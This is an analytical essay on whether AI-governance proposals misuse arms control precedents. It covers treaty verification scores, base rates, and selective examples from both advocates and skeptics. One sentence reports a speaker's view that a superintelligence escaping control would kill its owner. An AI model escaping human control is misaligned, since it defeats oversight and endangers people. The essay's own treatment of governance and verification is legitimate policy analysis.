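Judging whether AI proposals favor unusual treaties requires knowing what typical treaties look like. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements made since 1817, first released in June 2024, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. Their figures come from short articles produced in this quick exercise and are best treated as rough.

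Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has the right to check what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
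- **None.**

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50. (A heading in the article applies the figure to "all regulated weapons," but the article counts agreements.) States made 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Those 19 make up 15 percent of the total, not counting any from earlier decades.

By these figures, the treaties that AI governance proposals often cite are not typical, but the categories are loose. Wan, Tefera and colleagues define verified compliance by the presence of an independent body, yet their examples include SALT, INF and START, under which the two sides checked each other, without any inspections in the case of SALT I.

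Counting new agreements also misses improvements to old ones. Well over 100 countries have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force since 2000, so inspectors gained much more access in years when the survey finds almost no new verified agreements.

States have also complied with agreements that lacked oversight. The 1963 Partial Test Ban provides for no inspections, reports or consultations, but the superpowers largely kept to it, partly because each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad. The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, presumably the oldest in the database, is an arsenal ceiling that limited the United States and Britain to a few small warships each on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain. It had no inspectors and is still in force, though probably more because of good relations than because of its terms.

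*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a separate exercise from the same event, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of verification methods a treaty provides, how much access inspectors get, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The first two carry the most weight. The table shows eight of the scores alongside what happened to each agreement.

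| Agreement | Verification score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired 2026 |
| INF | 54 | US withdrew 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 | US withdrew 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36 | In force without the US and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | In force |

START I, New START and INF have the three highest scores, and they are also the ceilings and bans that writers on AI governance cite most. START I scores at least 22 points above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, so it is far from typical of what arms control achieves.

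The four agreements with the most intensive verification have all ended or no longer include the United States, while the three with the least are still in force. States insist on inspections when a limit affects weapons they value, and those are also the limits they are most tempted to abandon, so this pattern does not show that inspections cause treaties to fail. By contrast, few governments ever wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. AI is closer to the weapons that states value, so an AI agreement would probably need verification like START's and face similar pressure to end.

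The scores are debatable. For example, the Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers to any station on the continent at any time, which is more access than a score of 17 suggests.

Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to "political symmetry", meaning that both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. Agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are just as dangerous. A deal between the United States and China would therefore have better precedents than a worldwide one. They expect reporting requirements and event-triggered checks to be more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data. A training cap at MIRI's level would need more than reporting and event-triggered checks.

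### What a base rate can show

The choice of precedents can greatly change the apparent success rate. In a hypothetical example, governments propose 100 agreements and sign 40 of them. Fifteen of the 40 include strong verification, and ten of those 15 work for at least a decade. The success rate is 67 percent among strongly verified treaties, 25 percent among signed treaties, and 10 percent among proposals. The last rate is the relevant one for an AI treaty that nobody has signed, because it is still a proposal.

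The Uppsala survey cannot supply that figure because it leaves out negotiations that produced no agreement, so the 1946 Baruch Plan would not count as a failure. Sarah Kreps's dataset, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, is a better starting point because it covers agreements proposed since 1945 and gives any dates of signature and entry into force. Even then, the answer would depend on how serious an idea has to be to count as a proposal.

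The same problem can mislead people who are optimistic about inspections. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses the 128 agreements to examine why some states sign a treaty and never ratify it. It compares agreements by how many verification methods they had, whether they had dispute procedures, and whether two countries or more than two took part. None of these made a statistically significant difference. Agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications, which might suggest that strict checks reassure states.

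But a government that dislikes inspections will often refuse to sign, so it never appears among the states that signed without ratifying. The comparison leaves out treaties that inspections prevented. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics matters more than treaty design, and mention the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban in 1999. They also point out that an AI company, unlike an army, can move to another country to escape strict rules. We can therefore learn little from weapons treaties about whether strict rules would drive AI companies abroad.

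A low base rate does not show that a particular agreement is impossible. In the invented example, 10 of the 100 proposals succeed, but the successes need not be spread evenly. Suppose ten of the proposals involved two evenly matched rivals who both feared the weapon, and four of those succeeded. The success rate would be 40 percent for that group and about 7 percent for the other 90 proposals. Whether AI belongs in the favorable group depends largely on the parity argument.

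There are so few cases that a writer can easily group them to get the answer they want. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that researchers who study early attempts at international control of atomic energy have warned about drawing conclusions from a single case, and about bias in the historical record. If a group contains only one case and that case failed, its success rate is zero, but that is weak evidence about the next attempt.

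### The defense of selective examples

Some uses of a precedent do not require a representative sample of cases. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the differences between the technologies matter less than critics suppose. Many of the works use nuclear history for vocabulary or warnings, or to make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss. Understanding why a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI can also be informative.

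This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses nuclear comparisons just because AI is different. But Hatz's review included only works that studied a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations for AI. Researchers who write such works are likely to find nuclear history useful, so the review is a better guide to how they use the comparison than to how often it misleads them. The claim about bold ideas is also limited, because the Baruch Plan shows only that governments once took such an idea seriously, not that they would agree to it.

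Scher defends the precedents more directly in the August 2025 talk about MIRI's proposal. The historical examples, which also include the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are meant to show that states have done similar things "to some extent," not to make the proposal look normal or easy. Scher is answering people who think regulating AI development is crazy, and a few successes are enough for that purpose.

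Scher also acknowledges several differences that make AI harder to govern. Companies develop AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. People do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, and the expected profits are far larger than those from the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol. Scher puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and Nvidia's market value at $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, but the AI industry is certainly much bigger.

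Scher thinks a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its owner too, and that this difference from nuclear weapons could help an AI treaty. It would help only if governments believed the risk was real.

Scher acknowledges the weaknesses of the precedents but is less careful about what they prove. After warning listeners not to conclude that "we totally know how to do this," Scher soon adds, "We know how to do this, we know how to do arms control." A handful of successes cannot establish that claim. The survey of 128 agreements would be a better test, and its results are not encouraging.

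Using precedents as templates has a separate defense, since a sound clause, such as START I's exchange of data, can remain useful after its treaty ends. Selection is still a problem if the drafter ignores cases where the same clause achieved little. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for challenge inspections, in which one country asks for an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The convention has been in force since 1997, and apparently no member has ever requested one. The procedure may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found it too provocative to use, so a drafter can copy it but can't know whether it works.

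### Selective use by skeptics

Opponents of AI treaties also choose their examples selectively. Dodge and Hochberg cite German cheating under the Treaty of Versailles, but Allied inspectors also supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of German guns, and Germany rearmed on a large scale after the inspectors left in 1927. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, but the worst known Soviet violation, the biological weapons program, did not breach a nuclear treaty.

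The INF Treaty's collapse is similarly incomplete evidence that arms control fails. If Baker has dated the banned Russian missile correctly, the treaty went roughly twenty years without a known serious violation. New START was in force for twelve years before Russia suspended it, and inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Anyone who says these treaties failed should explain what else would have produced those years of restraint. But twenty years of restraint would not be enough for advocates of a permanent halt to AI development.

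North Korea is another common example. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other country has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and then tested a nuclear weapon. This record makes the treaty look more effective than it is, since most members never wanted a bomb, but citing North Korea alone is more misleading.

Critics who recommend different precedents can also be selective. Klyman and Piliero present Obama and Xi's 2015 promise on hacking as evidence that agreements can restrain behavior, but leave out later American accusations that China broke it. They also recommend the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, without mentioning that the United States had accused Russia earlier in 2024 of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Agreements about conduct may still suit AI better than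 ceilings do, but their record is also mixed.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues face the same difficulty when they look for a hopeful precedent. They praise the talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, where supporters set a deadline, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and included civil society groups alongside governments. More than 100 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Their absence might be acceptable in a treaty meant to create a stigma, but a cap on AI training that left out the United States and China would restrain almost none of the training runs it was meant to limit.

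### Five borrowings tested

The table applies four questions to five of the comparisons already discussed, including one by skeptics. The third question is whether the author mentions the treaty's failures or, where the treaty serves as a warning, its successes. Only the chip register does well on most questions, largely because little depends on that comparison. Baker is the most open about failures, but Baker's conclusion still needs research that nobody has completed.

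| Borrowing | Is the same kind of thing limited? | Did the treaty have the effect claimed? | Does the author mention the other side of the record? | Does the conclusion need more than the precedent shows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 150-kiloton test limit, for MIRI's training cap | Partly. Both limit the size of an event, but FLOP measure what goes in and kilotons what comes out | Only weakly. The US went on to build warheads above the limit | Only in a general caution that precedents guarantee nothing | Yes. The cap is supposed to halt progress, not just hinder it |
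| START I's data exchange, for MIRI's chip register | Yes. Both list durable objects and where they are, though chips are smaller and far more numerous | Yes. It gave each side an inventory to check | Partly. A footnote says the treaty limited deployed warheads, and the register also covers stored chips | No. It only has to show how states can set up a register |
| START I's warhead cuts, for a training cap below the current state of the art | No. The treaty cut existing weapons, while the cap blocks new models | Partly. It cut warheads as the treaty counted them, not whole stockpiles | Partly, in the same footnote | Yes. Giving up old weapons is different from giving up better ones |
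| The nuclear verification record, for Baker's view that states could check rules on large training runs | No. No nuclear treaty checked what computers were doing | Mostly. The strongest systems have no known serious failure, but few states have tested them | Yes, in detail | Yes. Researchers must first find a secure way to check how chips are used |
| Versailles and Soviet arms control, for Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would cheat | No. Neither involved a mostly civilian technology | Partly. Both countries cheated, but inspections also achieved a good deal | Not where they draw the comparison | Yes. Neither case is evidence about China's intentions |
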